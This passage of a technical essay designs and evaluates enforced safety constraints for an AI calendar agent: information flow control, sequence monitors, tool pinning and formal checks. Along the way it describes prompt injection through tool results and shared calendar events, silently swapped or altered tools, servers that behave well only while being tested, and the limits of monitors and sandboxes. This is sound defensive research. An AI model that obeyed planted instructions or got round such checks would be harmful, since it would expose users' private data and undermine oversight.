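The four hints cover part of what Doshi and colleagues mean by capabilities. `openWorldHint` bears somewhat on trust, since the maintainers recommend treating outside content as possibly untrusted. None of the hints describes confidentiality. A joint proposal from GitHub and OpenAI for trust and sensitivity labels was still a draft in March 2026. According to the charter of the Model Context Protocol's interest group on annotations, there are six separate proposals to change the annotations.

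Clients, the programs on the agent's side, may trust the hints only if they trust the server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the current specification, requires this. The reference for one of the official software kits, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, adds that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on hints from an untrusted server, because a server can label a tool read-only and then delete the user's files. The maintainers also report that many servers supply no hints and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. For guarantees, the maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing.

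Even accurate hints would be too coarse for SPEC1, because `list_events` returns the clinic appointment and Bob's meeting together and one label on the tool can't separate them. The specification allows parts of a tool's result to be labeled with their intended audience, but the values in its example are "user" and "assistant", which can't express that Bob may see one event and not another. The interest group plans to discuss whether tool results should carry annotations like those on tools now.

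The calendar agent doesn't need such labels because SPEC1 ties privacy to attendance, so a program can determine who may see an event from the attendee list that the calendar returns. If the calendar returns a truncated list that omits Bob, SPEC1 fails safely, since the program treats him as a non-attendee and blocks the email. But the program would violate SPEC2 without raising an error, because it can't tell from the list that Bob must be notified.

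*APPA* handles missing labels conservatively, so any call it permits with incomplete labels would also pass with complete ones, though it may refuse some harmless calls. A false label is worse, because a program will let the clinic appointment through if it is wrongly labeled public. Doshi and colleagues think developers can probably trust the labels on tools built in-house. For tools from elsewhere, they suggest approved vendors or certification, and perhaps eventually checking a label against the tool's code. An open market in which agents find their own tools would still need some way to establish that the labels can be trusted.

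### When the two specifications conflict

A simple way of enforcing SPEC1 makes SPEC2 impossible to satisfy, even though each looks reasonable on its own. Doshi and colleagues do not analyze this conflict. The analysis below is new, and nobody has tried it on a running agent.

Suppose the program labels each piece of data with the set of people who may see it. The clinic appointment has the label {user} and the meeting has the label {user, Bob}. The agent calls `list_events` to look for clashes, and both events enter the model's context. Whatever the model writes next could draw on either event, so the only people who can safely read it are those allowed to see both:

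{user} ∩ {user, Bob} = {user}

The user approves three o'clock and the agent moves the meeting. SPEC2 now requires an email to Bob, but Bob is not in {user}, so the blocklist stops it. The program would block even an email that said only "The meeting is now at three", because it checks what the model has read, not what the email says.

The refusal also comes after the meeting has moved, while Bob still has the old time, so the check prevents H-1 but causes H-2. The cautious policy of blocking `send_email` after `list_events` has the same effect on every notice, because the agent can't find a clash without listing the events.

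Combining labels in this way is crude, but *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that when several pieces of data go into a language model, a program can currently only assume that the output carries all their labels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) warns that the label on an agent's context can quickly become too restrictive.

This gradual spread of restrictions is called label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues measured it in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), using a simulation with no language model. They generated more than 9,000 abstract tasks, divided the tool calls among several agents, and counted the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Routing everything through a central coordinator raised that share, because the coordinator picked up the label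 of everything it passed on. With four sensitive calls in a task of twenty, the share was about five percentage points higher than when the agents communicated directly. Keeping the sensitive tools with particular agents reduced the spread, but no arrangement stopped it. Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need declassification, a controlled way to relax a label. Their simulation didn't allow any, so it shows how far labels spread but not how many real tasks would fail.

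The calendar agent can resolve the conflict by masking unrelated events before it writes the email, as Doshi and colleagues suggest. Ordinary code has to do the masking, because a model that has read about the clinic can't be relied on to leave it out of the email. The code would start the drafting step with a fresh context containing only the meeting and its new time.

Even then, the agent chose three o'clock because of the clinic appointment, which is private information. On a strict reading of SPEC1, the new time is therefore also private to Bob, and somebody has to release it. SPEC1 allows the user to confirm privacy labels, so the program can treat the user's approval of the move as permission to tell the attendees only the new time. Bob may still guess that something came up at noon, which is hard to avoid if the meeting has to move.

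Another solution is for the program to label each field of each event separately and compose the notice itself from the meeting's title, place and approved time. The model chooses which event to announce but must not write the text. If it read the labelled fields and wrote the email in its own words, the program would again have to assume that any of those fields could have influenced the email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats how finely to label a model's context as an open problem, because the model processes the context as one stream that may mix several sources.

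| How the notice is written | Who may read it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes it after reading every event | User | The program blocks it, and Bob has the old time |
| The model writes it in a fresh context with only the meeting and the approved time | User, Bob | Bob gets the notice |
| The program fills it in from the meeting's fields and the approved time | User, Bob | Bob gets the notice |

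Doshi and colleagues' formal model also contains safe runs in which the participants get their emails, so the two specifications are compatible. The conflict comes from labelling the whole context at once.

### What each mechanism guarantees

Narrowing a tool's parameters gives one of the strongest guarantees with the least machinery. If `send_email` accepts only an event's ID and a recipient, the model can't add a sentence about the clinic. MCP supports this, since each tool declares the inputs it accepts and the specification requires servers to validate them. The model can still pick the wrong event or recipient, so other checks have to cover those errors. Doshi and colleagues justify using an agent for this job partly because it may negotiate over email. An agent restricted to these two inputs can't negotiate, though this seems a small loss for routine notices.

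Access rights determine whether an agent can use a resource at all. They hold even if the model makes a serious mistake, because the calendar or mail service enforces them. Under MCP, a server can also list only the tools that the caller has permission to use. But allowing or blocking a whole service doesn't help much here, because the agent needs both the calendar and email to do its job. Finer rights are more useful because they can limit what the agent sees within a service. The calendar service could show only that the user is busy at noon, so the title of the clinic appointment would never reach the model.

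A sequence monitor checks the order of calls. Kamath and colleagues built one, Agent-C, which records every call, its inputs and its result. Before a new call runs, Agent-C tests whether the record would still satisfy the rules with that call added. In their shop example, the agent may look up an order only after a successful identity check on the customer who owns it. If a call would break a rule, Agent-C has the model generate another, up to a limit on retries.

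For the calendar agent, a monitor could require a recorded approval for the exact event and time before each move. It could not determine whether an email reveals too much. It also could not rule out UCA-4, because its check and the move are separate steps. To rule out UCA-4, the calendar service itself has to check the slot and write the event in a single step.

Information flow control follows data regardless of wording. A filter that searches for the word "clinic" will miss "a medical matter", but a label on the source covers both. The method can also track trust. According to *SPA* (2026), a system called FIDES combines the confidentiality and trust labels of everything its planning model has seen, and blocks calls that violate a tool's policy on either. This would protect the calendar agent from instructions in an outsider's invitation. If applied strictly, it could also make the agent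 useless, because one outside invitation would make the whole context untrusted and block every move. As with confidentiality, the remedy is to keep the text away from the planning model. That model could receive only the start and end times of outside events, which can't contain instructions.

Requiring human confirmation ensures that the agent doesn't act until somebody says yes, but that person may not have understood the question. A yes to one question also doesn't cover the agent's next action, such as the email in the clinic story. The MCP specification recommends that clients show users a tool's inputs before calling it, which here would mean showing the email itself.

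The standard objection to confirmation requests is that people stop reading them if an agent asks too often. Doshi and colleagues cite research on this fatigue, and the MCP maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxing. Doshi and colleagues propose asking only when a decision could lead to an actual loss. That is sensible, but they have yet to measure whether it keeps users attentive. In the design above, the calendar agent would ask once for each move, and again only before adding something private.

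A model-based judge can give the wrong verdict. It is a second language model that reads the draft and decides whether it is safe, and it can miss a sensitive detail for the same reasons as the first. Doshi and colleagues add that it may also block harmless emails. A judge is useful because it understands meaning. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses one to catch private information that pattern filters miss because the agent has reworded it. Ordinary code runs the judge whenever the agent calls a tool that writes or shares data, so the agent can't skip the check. The judge answers with a single word so that it can't leak anything in an explanation. Because its answer can still be wrong, a judge is best kept as an extra check where free text is unavoidable.

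### The calendar agent's constraints and tests

The table below assigns a mechanism to each constraint on the calendar agent. It assumes narrower versions of the two state-changing tools. `update_event` accepts only an event's ID and a new time. `send_email` accepts an event's ID, a recipient and an optional note, and the program writes the rest of the email. The agent can no longer cancel events or edit descriptions, so the user would have to do both himself.

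In the tests, a script replaces the model and either makes the forbidden call or omits the required one. A test with the real model could pass just because the model happened to behave well. Nobody has yet run these proposed designs and tests.

| UCA or hazard | Constraint | Enforcement mechanism | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UCA-1:** approved move not made | The agent must call `update_event` within a set time after the user approves a move to resolve a clash. | Mustlist: the program keeps a list of approved moves, and makes any that the model omits. | Approve a move and have the script stop. The meeting must still move. |
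| **UCA-2:** move without approval | The agent must not move an event unless the user has approved that move. | Sequence monitor: it looks for a recorded approval of the same event and time. | Approve three o'clock and request four. The monitor must refuse. |
| **UCA-3:** private details in an event | The agent must not write details into an event that its attendees may not see. | Narrower parameters: `update_event` has no field for text. | Add a description to the call. The server must reject it. |
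| **UCA-4:** move into a taken slot | The agent must not move an event into a slot that another event has taken. | Calendar service: it checks the slot and writes the event in one step. | Book the slot just before the call. The move must fail. |
| **UCA-5:** no notice of a change | The agent must notify everyone who attended before or after a change, within a set time. | Mustlist: the program compares the old and new attendee lists, and sends any missing notices. | Remove Carol, move the meeting and have the script stop. Bob and Carol must both get a notice. |
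| **UCA-6:** private details in an email | The agent must not send details that the recipient may not see. | Information flow control: the program fills in the notice from fields the recipient may see. The user must confirm the exact wording of any note. | Put the clinic appointment in the note and withhold confirmation. Check the message that arrives in Bob's inbox, including any earlier emails quoted below it. |
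| **UCA-7:** notice before the move | The agent must not announce a move before `update_event` has made it. | Sequence monitor: it waits for the calendar to report success. | Make `update_event` fail. Nobody must get a notice. |
| **H-1** has occurred | The system must detect the disclosure and keep the details from spreading further. [SC-1] | Mail log: a program compares sent emails with private events, alerts the user and stops further emails about the event. | Bypass the other checks and send a marked phrase from a private event to a test inbox. The user must get an alert. |
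| **H-2** has occurred | The system must detect that somebody has the wrong schedule and correct them before the meeting. [SC-2] | Delivery check: the program reads bounce notices and asks the user to phone. | Give Bob a dead address. The user must get an alert before the meeting. |

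## Checking that the links stay current when tools are added

The calendar agent's table of constraints covers the three tools the agent had when the analyst wrote it. Developers keep adding tools, and MCP makes this easy, as Doshi and colleagues point out. Somebody has to remember to reopen the analysis each time if it is kept in a document, but if the team stores it as data, a program can compare it with the agent's current tools after every change and stop a release when the analysis doesn't cover one of them.

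The coverage check below combines parts that separate research groups have published. The combination and the worked example are new, and nobody has run them on a working agent.

### The analysis as data

Each row of the constraint table becomes a record, and each trace link becomes a field that names another record, a piece of code or a test. For the email that leaks private details, the record might look like this:

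| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Control action | `send_email` |
| Type | Given |
| UCA | UCA-6 |
| Hazard | H-1 |
| Constraint | The agent must not send details that the recipient may not see. |
| Code | `fill_notice` in `notices.py` |
| Test | `test_private_note_stays_out` |

The check applies four rules to these records:

1. Every state-changing tool on the agent's tool list appears in the analysis as a control action.
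2. Every control action has, for each of the four types, either a UCA linked to a hazard or a reason why the type does not apply.
3. Every UCA has a constraint.
4. Every constraint names code that exists and a test that fails when somebody disables that code.

The tool list in rule 1 has to come from the running agent, because a list taken from the analysis would omit any tool the analyst had overlooked. Somebody also has to decide which tools change state. The cautious default is to treat every tool as state-changing until a person has recorded a reason not to, much as MCP does when a server leaves out `readOnlyHint`.

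The second half of rule 4 guards against tests that pass for the wrong reason. The test for UCA-6 puts the clinic appointment in a note and then looks for it in Bob's inbox. If the test's mail account is broken, no email arrives and the test passes, whether or not the filter works. The program therefore runs each test twice. The test must pass with the mechanism on and fail with it off. Software engineers do something similar in mutation testing, where they damage a program on purpose to see whether its tests fail.

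Some mechanisms are hard to disable. For example, the calendar service's check for a taken slot, which prevents UCA-4, may belong to another company, so the team would need a stand-in calendar without the check. If two mechanisms enforce the same constraint, the test may still pass with one disabled because the other still works, so each mechanism needs its own test.

A simple ratio measures progress:

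coverage = complete slots ÷ (4 × state-changing tools)

A slot is complete if it is marked "not applicable" with a reason, or if every UCA in it has a hazard, a constraint, working code and a valid test. Of the calendar agent's eight slots, six hold UCAs and two are marked "not applicable". Coverage is the share of slots that are complete, so it would be 8/8 once a team had built the code and tests. A release should require full coverage, because the ratio weights all slots equally and a single incomplete slot may be the one that covers leaks of medical appointments.

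### Adding `share_calendar`

Suppose users want colleagues to see when they are free. The developers add a `share_calendar` tool, which takes a person's address and gives that person permission to read the user's calendar. The agent now has three state-changing tools, the number of slots rises from 8 to 12, and coverage falls to 8/12, or 67%.

The analyst might fill the four new slots like this:

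| Type | `share_calendar` |
|---|---|
| Withheld | Not applicable: attendees learn of changes by email, so nobody depends on opening the calendar. |
| Given | **UCA-8:** The agent calls `share_calendar` when the calendar contains details that the new reader may not see. [H-1] |
| Too early, too late or out of order | **UCA-9:** The agent calls `share_calendar` after the user has withdrawn his request to share. [H-1] |
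| Stopped too soon or applied too long | **UCA-10:** The agent leaves the calendar shared after the reader's need for it has ended. [H-1] |

The duration type applies here because access lasts after the call. The agent has no tool for revoking access, so the team has to add one or put an expiry date on each permission. Checking the calendar only when the agent makes the call would miss events added later. A user might share a harmless calendar on Monday and book a clinic appointment on Thursday, which would disclose the appointment without any further call by the agent. It would be better for the calendar service to show readers only the times when the user is busy.

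Suppose the developers release the tool before anybody has filled these slots. All eight old slots still pass. The test for UCA-6 puts the clinic appointment in a note, and the note doesn't reach Bob's inbox. But Bob can read the appointment in the calendar. SPEC1 has the same gap, since it restricts only `send_email`.

A rule that refers to labels instead of tool names would stay current longer as tools are added. The rule that Doshi and colleagues suggest, which keeps private data out of any tool that writes to the outside, would apply to a correctly labelled new tool as soon as it was added. It might still fail for `share_calendar`, because the call contains only Bob's address and the calendar service sends him the events directly. The rule works for this tool only if the program counts the whole calendar as data that the call sends.

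### What a tool-by-tool check misses

Once the analyst has filled the new slots and the team has built the mechanisms, coverage is 12/12, but the check has looked at each tool separately. Doshi and colleagues argue that an agent's risks come less from individual calls than from how tools, data and contexts combine. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which copying a file and publishing a project, both ordinary things to ask for, together exposed a private key. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied a configuration file containing the key into a new project and later published the project on GitHub.

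With *n* tools there are *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of distinct tools, so the fourth tool raises the number from 6 to 12. All six new pairs include `share_calendar`:

| First call | Second call | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `list_events` | `share_calendar` | The agent gets a shortened list without the clinic appointment and concludes that the calendar is safe to share. |
| `share_calendar` | `list_events` | If readers can also edit, one of them can write instructions into an event, and the agent then reads them. |
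| `update_event` | `share_calendar` | Nothing beyond UCA-8. |
| `share_calendar` | `update_event` | Readers who don't attend an event can see that it has moved. |
| `send_email` | `share_calendar` | A notice gave Bob only the new time, and now he can look up the reason for the move. |
| `share_calendar` | `send_email` | The agent assumes that readers will see a change for themselves and sends no notice. |

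Most of these pairs of calls lead back to an unsafe control action already in the analysis, but the second pair gives an outsider a new way to feed instructions to the agent. This problem occurs only when the two calls are made in that order.

Adding a tool therefore means going back over all four steps of STPA:

- **Losses and hazards.** The losses stay as they are. H-1 needs new wording, since it covers details that the system has "delivered", and sharing makes them available to somebody who may not have looked yet. If readers can edit, the analyst needs another hazard for unauthorised changes.
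- **Control structure.** The diagram gains a command that changes who can read the calendar. It also needs new feedback, because none of the agent's tools returns the list of people who already have access.
- **Unsafe control actions.** Besides filling the new slots, the analyst has to reread the old ones. UCA-3 concerns event text that the attendees may not see, and it should now cover everyone who can open the event.
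- **Loss scenarios.** Old UCAs can have new causes. The agent may now fail to notify Bob because it expects him to look at the shared calendar.

A reason for "not applicable" can also go out of date. The one in the table above relies on email notices. If the team later removed `send_email`, the slot would still be filled, but its reason would be false.

A program can't do this rereading, but a fifth rule can require a person to do it. Each hazard must include the tool list for which a person last judged its constraints sufficient. When the list changes, the program marks every hazard as unreviewed and blocks the release. The calendar agent has only two hazards, so the review would be short.

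This check gets much harder as an agent gains tools. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that a small system with 20 control actions can have 80 UCAs and 320 loss scenarios. Twenty tools also make 380 ordered pairs, and some leaks require three calls. The list of pairs helps the reviewer think of combinations to check, but the reviewer will still miss some. This is another reason to give agents few tools.

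### Parts that others have published

The published work most similar to rules 2 to 4 is the tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, which uses a language model to carry out STPA. The model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary code then creates one slot for each combination of controller, control action and type of UCA. The model must fill each slot with either a UCA or a reason why that type does not apply. For each UCA, the code creates another slot for a constraint.

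When the tool analysed its own design with Claude Opus 4.8, the model filled all 156 slots, and every UCA had a hazard and a constraint. The paper acknowledges that the code guarantees this, so the result is little evidence of the entries' quality. The model marked none of the slots "not applicable", which is a little suspicious because it implies that each of the 39 control actions could stop too soon or go on too long. Some actions, such as a calendar agent sending an email, can do neither. Each of the 15 hazards also had at least one UCA, which is more informative because the code did not require it.

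In another run, a model's answers broke off in eight slots. The tool recorded these slots as "not applicable" so that the run could continue, and logged what had happened. A coverage check must count such slots as open, because otherwise a truncated answer would raise the coverage ratio.

The tool also has a version of rule 4's link to code. A file called `sc_trace.py` maps each of the tool's 29 principles to the file and symbol (a named piece of code, such as a function) that enforce it. For example, it maps the principle that nobody should export an analysis before validation to the code that blocks the export. An automated test confirms that each symbol exists. The test catches a deleted or renamed function, but not one that still exists and no longer does anything, which is why rule 4 also calls for a test with the code disabled. The map covers only the analysis tool's own principles,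 so it would need new entries for an agent's tools.

Finally, each run records the software version, the model, its settings, the full command, and hashes of the system description and the principles. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. An engineer can therefore tell whether an old analysis was based on the current system description. For an agent, the record should also include a hash of the tool list, which the fifth rule needs.

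Raeisdanaei and colleagues make the link in the opposite direction, from code to analysis. Their open-source library represents losses, hazards and UCAs as Python objects that refer to one another, so engineers can keep them under version control with the rest of the software instead of in a Word or Excel file. In one of their examples, each software component is linked to the STPA responsibilities it is meant to fulfil, and the program stops with an error if a component has none. This check finds code that nobody has analysed. An agent's developers would want to use it alongside `sc_trace.py`, which finds principles that nobody has implemented.

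Recorded links can also be incomplete in ways these checks would not find. Raeisdanaei and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge 75 pairs of hazards and losses from examples in the *STPA Handbook*. It found every link in the handbook and suggested others, some of them clearly right. For instance, the handbook's radiation therapy example does not link the hazard that a non-patient receives unnecessary radiation to the loss of injury to a patient or non-patient. Since the method's own developers missed this link, a team in a hurry could miss similar ones. The model's suggestions still need review, because half of the links it proposed for radiation therapy were not in the handbook, and only some of those were oversights.

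### Tools that change on their own

An MCP tool can change even when the developers leave the agent's code alone, because the tool may run on somebody else's server. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes servers that swap a tool's description after a security review, alter the code behind it or redirect its traffic to an attacker. It also warns of small changes that look harmless one at a time but together make the tool malicious. According to the catalogue, MCP clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing tool definitions, explains that clients typically don't fetch and verify the definition again once a user has approved the tool, so a change doesn't prompt a new request for approval.

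Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026 and compared successive versions of the 8,900 that had more than one. Of these, 51.1% had changed the description, software packages or network address they advertise. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning that every identifier stayed the same while the description or destination changed. And 370 servers, or 4.2%, had moved to a different host under the same name.

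These figures don't show that attacks are common. Any rewritten description counts as a silent change, and Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine. His scan of the source code of 14,353 servers also found no explicit instructions to the model hidden in tool descriptions. But neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also doesn't store tool definitions, so even its complete history can't show that a calendar server has added a tool or changed the inputs a tool accepts.

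Pinning catches changed tool definitions. When the analyst completes a tool's slots, the program stores a hash of the tool's name, description and inputs. The gateway between agent and server recomputes the hash at each connection. If the hashes differ, the gateway blocks the tool and the check reopens its slots. The gateway also blocks any tool with no stored hash, because that tool is new. Kraishan recommends that clients also pin the server's host and the software package, and tell the user about any difference.

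Pinning will flag many harmless changes. Somebody still has to read each new description, because the model uses it to decide when to call the tool, and a reworded sentence can change the agent's behaviour. This is little work for one approved calendar server, but a team with fifty community servers may well start approving changes without reading them.

Pinning a tool's definition also doesn't detect changes in the tool's behaviour if the definition stays the same. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program meant to detect such changes by testing the tool itself. When a team admits a tool, the program sends it up to 512 test inputs and records the responses. Later it repeats a random selection of those inputs and refuses the tool if the responses differ too much.

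Chen and colleagues also replayed recorded inputs to 59 real tools over eleven weeks, with each server fixed to an exact version. Seven tools still returned different responses. Three were weather tools with legitimate content updates, and one recommended pages of Amazon's documentation. The other three changed after a reinstallation, because the server's fixed version still allowed a newer version of a library it depended on. They found no sign of malice in any of the changes.

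Random tests can miss a rare change. If a change affects a share φ of the possible inputs, and any difference raises an alarm, then *m* random tests all miss it with probability (1 − φ)^*m*. For a change that affects one input in twenty, 32 tests miss it about 19% of the time. If an email tool began copying a stranger only on messages about clinics, the change would be much harder to catch. If the tool also returned the same "sent" response, no number of tests could catch the change, because the program compares only responses.

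In an experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced some of an agent's tools with altered versions. The altered tools gave the agent wrong values in 15 of 16 tasks without the check and in 9 of 16 with it. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test inputs never triggered the change. The benchmark scored every task as a success throughout, so the success rate did not reveal the errors.

The method suits read-only tools best. Each test runs the tool, so testing `send_email` sends real emails, and Chen and colleagues say tests must be limited to read-only calls or a sandbox. The calendar agent's team could test against a dummy account, but a server designed to deceive might detect the account and behave correctly during the test.

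### Discovering what an unknown tool does

Rule 1 depends on knowing which tools change state, and a tool's description may leave that out. Adam and colleagues, at Brown University, give the example of a tool that writes a file, as its description says, but also reports the size of the contents to a metrics service. They propose finding such effects by static analysis, in which a program examines everything the tool's code could do without running it. The result is a short list they call a synopsis, which for the file tool would show that the content can end up both in a file and on the network.

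The synopsis shows that the tool writes files but not which ones, because the path is known only when the tool is called. The tool's developer therefore wraps each file write or network connection in its own small sandbox, which checks the actual path or address against the policy for that call. The static analysis confirms that the developer has wrapped every effect and that the code can't tamper with the policy.

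Adam and colleagues tested a prototype on three scenarios, each in a harmless and a harmful version. Static analysis alone blocked all three harmful versions but also one harmless one. Combining it with sandboxes gave the right result in all six cases, which is encouraging but very little evidence. The prototype works only on tools written in Rust, and many tools are written in Python or JavaScript, which are harder to analyse. Developers must change their code, and the server must prove that it is running the analysed code. The prototype also takes the policy as given, so somebody still has to do the work of an STPA to decide what the policy should be.

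For the coverage check, a synopsis could replace the server's own read-only label for a tool. It would help less with `share_calendar`, because moving an event and sharing the whole calendar may both appear as a network write to the same calendar service. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that their prototype filters web access by domain, although requests within one domain can have very different effects. Static analysis would flag the new tool as state-changing, but the analyst would still have to work out that it can expose a clinic appointment.

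### Missing, broken and insufficient

The links between an analysis and an agent can fail in three ways, and a program can find only two of them by itself.

| Failure | Example | What finds it |
|---|---|---|
| A link is missing. | `share_calendar` has no slots. | Rules 1 to 3 |
| A link is broken. | A developer renames `fill_notice`, or a server changes a tool's definition. | Rule 4, or the comparison of hashes |
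| The link is intact, but the mechanism no longer suffices. | The email filter works, and Bob reads the shared calendar. | A person who reviews the hazard |

A mechanism can also become insufficient when the model is replaced, even if no tool is added. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* includes the constraint that safeguards must match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities at all times. A sandbox that contained one model may not contain its successor, but every link still passes because the tools and the sandbox's code haven't changed. Mechanisms that refuse a call regardless of what the model proposes, such as a missing text field, are less exposed to this problem than a sandbox around a shell or a second model that judges emails.

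Human confirmation can weaken without any change to the software. The test for a private note checks only that nothing goes out when the user withholds confirmation, so it still passes after the user has stopped reading the requests. A team could have the program reopen the affected hazards when the model changes or when users start approving nearly every request within a second or two. The team has to think of each signal in advance and may miss some, so it should also review the hazards on a fixed schedule and after every incident.

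## What formal models and benchmarks show about enforced constraints

A complete set of trace links is of little use if the mechanisms they lead to don't work. Doshi and colleagues used a formal model to check a design for the calendar agent's constraints, and other groups have measured how similar checks perform on working agents.

### The calendar agent in Alloy

Doshi and colleagues wrote their model in Alloy, a language for describing systems in first-order logic. The model defines what can happen, and the Alloy Analyzer searches for a sequence of events, or trace, with a property the user specifies. The model contains no language model and runs no tools. The Analyzer tries every sequence the definitions allow, so nobody has to predict what a language model would choose.

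The model describes execution steps, the functions of the tools and the messages between them, with labels for confidentiality and integrity. It also defines what each tool accepts. For example, `send_email` requires an address, a title and content, and must not receive unrelated private information unless somebody has explicitly declassified it.

A hazard becomes a predicate, a condition that is true or false in a given state. For example, `private_leak` is true if private data has reached a tool that isn't authorised to receive it. This is roughly H-1 restricted to tool calls. Mitigations are steps, like `UserConfirmation` and `Declassify`, that must occur at particular points in the trace, such as before data goes to an untrusted destination.

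Without any policies, the Analyzer quickly found counterexamples, such as private data ending up in an external email. With the policies and mitigation steps in force, it found none. They still allowed traces in which the agent creates an event, reschedules it and emails the participants without leaking anything. These traces matter because a policy that banned all email would also have eliminated the leaks.

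### What a bounded search leaves open

The Analyzer checks every trace up to a size limit. Finding no counterexample proves that the policies work for those traces, but a longer trace could still break them. Doshi and colleagues don't report the limit they used.

Suppose the calendar labels everything in a meeting as visible to its attendees, and the policy relies on that label. The agent could list the events, copy a detail of the clinic appointment into the description of Bob's meeting, list the events again and email Bob the description. The email violates SPEC1, but it is the fourth call, so a search limited to three calls would miss it. Raising the limit takes much more computation, because three tools can be called in 81 different orders over four calls and 59,049 over ten, before counting the possible recipients, contents and labels. Engineers who use limited searches like this generally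 expect design flaws to show up in small examples. That seems reasonable for an agent with three tools, but it doesn't prove that longer sequences are safe.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small programming language for agents and proves an information-flow guarantee for every program in it, including agents that write and run code. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the result. Because a language model's output is random, the guarantee is about probabilities. Roughly, changing the secret data can't change the probability of anything an outsider observes. The guarantee doesn't cover what an outsider could infer from whether the program finishes.

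Neither approach protects against a wrong label on the data or a wrong declaration of what a tool does. *APPA* gives the example of a tool, `share_legal_packet`, that both reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider. A monitor that checks only what the agent has already read would allow the call. Before the call runs, *APPA* adds the label declared for the tool's result, and so blocks the call. If the declaration left out the ledger, the email would be sent before the monitor could examine the result.

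The real program can also differ from the model. According to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), a guarantee holds at runtime only if the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and the facts it receives match what happened. The paper's own monitor, FORGE, doesn't intercept raw network connections that an agent's code opens directly.

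Finally, the Alloy result shows that there is a safe way to reschedule the meeting, but a language model might not find it. Researchers have to measure how often it does.

### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

Many of the measurements use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out 97 tasks with simulated tools for office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. In runs that include an attack, a tool's result contains planted instructions, and the benchmark records whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

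Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, used AgentDojo to test FIDES, a Microsoft system that tracks confidentiality and trust labels. FIDES stores untrusted text in variables, so the planning model sees only a variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, can read the variable and extract an answer. Ordinary code then checks each tool call against a policy. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks switched off, and none with them on.

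Adding the policy checks cut the ordinary agent's task completion from about 84% to 42%, averaged over the four settings with no attacks. FIDES completed 50%. Completion fell sharply in the banking setting because many of its tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent. A stronger model handled the variables better. In the travel setting, FIDES completed 41% of tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a reasoning model.

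Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies under the same monitor, FORGE. It records the messages and tool results that could have influenced each action, and evaluates rules over that record. The first policy, from FIDES, blocked consequential calls once untrusted content was in the agent's context. The second checked each action and its arguments to determine whether the user had requested the effect and whether the destination came from an acceptable source, so a call could pass even after the agent had read untrusted content. All four configurations below used GPT-4o and repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a mild defence.

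| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A model picks the allowed tools in advance | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE with the policy on individual actions | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The two FORGE policies stopped nearly the same share of attacks, but the second let the agent finish almost twice as many tasks. Much of the loss in completed tasks therefore depends on how precisely the rule describes the danger. Even the better policy lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by about 21 percentage points, a large loss for a company that has never suffered an attack. The mean running time rose from 5.9 seconds to 7.7 with the second policy and to 10.2 with the FIDES policy.

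Some of the remaining "successes" were calls that FORGE had blocked, which AgentDojo can count as successful attacks because the agent attempted them. The rest were in the agent's final reply to the user, which FORGE did not check. No constraint on tool calls prevents a false reply. In STPA's terms, such a reply is false feedback to the user, the higher controller, who may act on it.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a list of permitted tools and arguments from the user's request and revise it as results arrive. A solver, which is ordinary software that can't be persuaded by text, checks whether each revision would permit anything new. Revisions that only narrow the list take effect at once, while expansions need approval. On AgentDojo, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the test approved every expansion automatically to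 imitate a careless user. On a second benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. Only 6% of the revisions on AgentDojo were expansions, so a human reviewer would not have been asked for approval often.

These percentages are comparable only within a study. With no defence, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 39.9% of the time in Shi and colleagues' test and 25.2% in Palumbo and colleagues'. Newer models also resist the standard attack better on their own. Shi and colleagues measured a 6.8% success rate for attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 without a defence, and 0.5% with *Progent*.

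*APPA*, whose first author works for the software vendor Archestra, reports no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs, with 64% to 91% of tasks completed. If those runs were independent and typical, the true attack success rate would be below about 0.23% with 95% confidence. But attackers look for untypical cases, so the rate they achieve could be higher.

CaMeL, another design from 2025, derives the plan from the user's trusted request so that untrusted data can't alter the sequence of steps. Shi and colleagues note that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal architecture and that the agent completes fewer tasks with it.

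Results on AgentDojo's tasks may also understate the drawbacks of enforced constraints for longer jobs. In Gregory and colleagues' simulation of label creep, routing data through intermediary agents made labels spread further, and this effect grew as tasks lengthened from 4 tool calls to 20.

### Tests without an attacker

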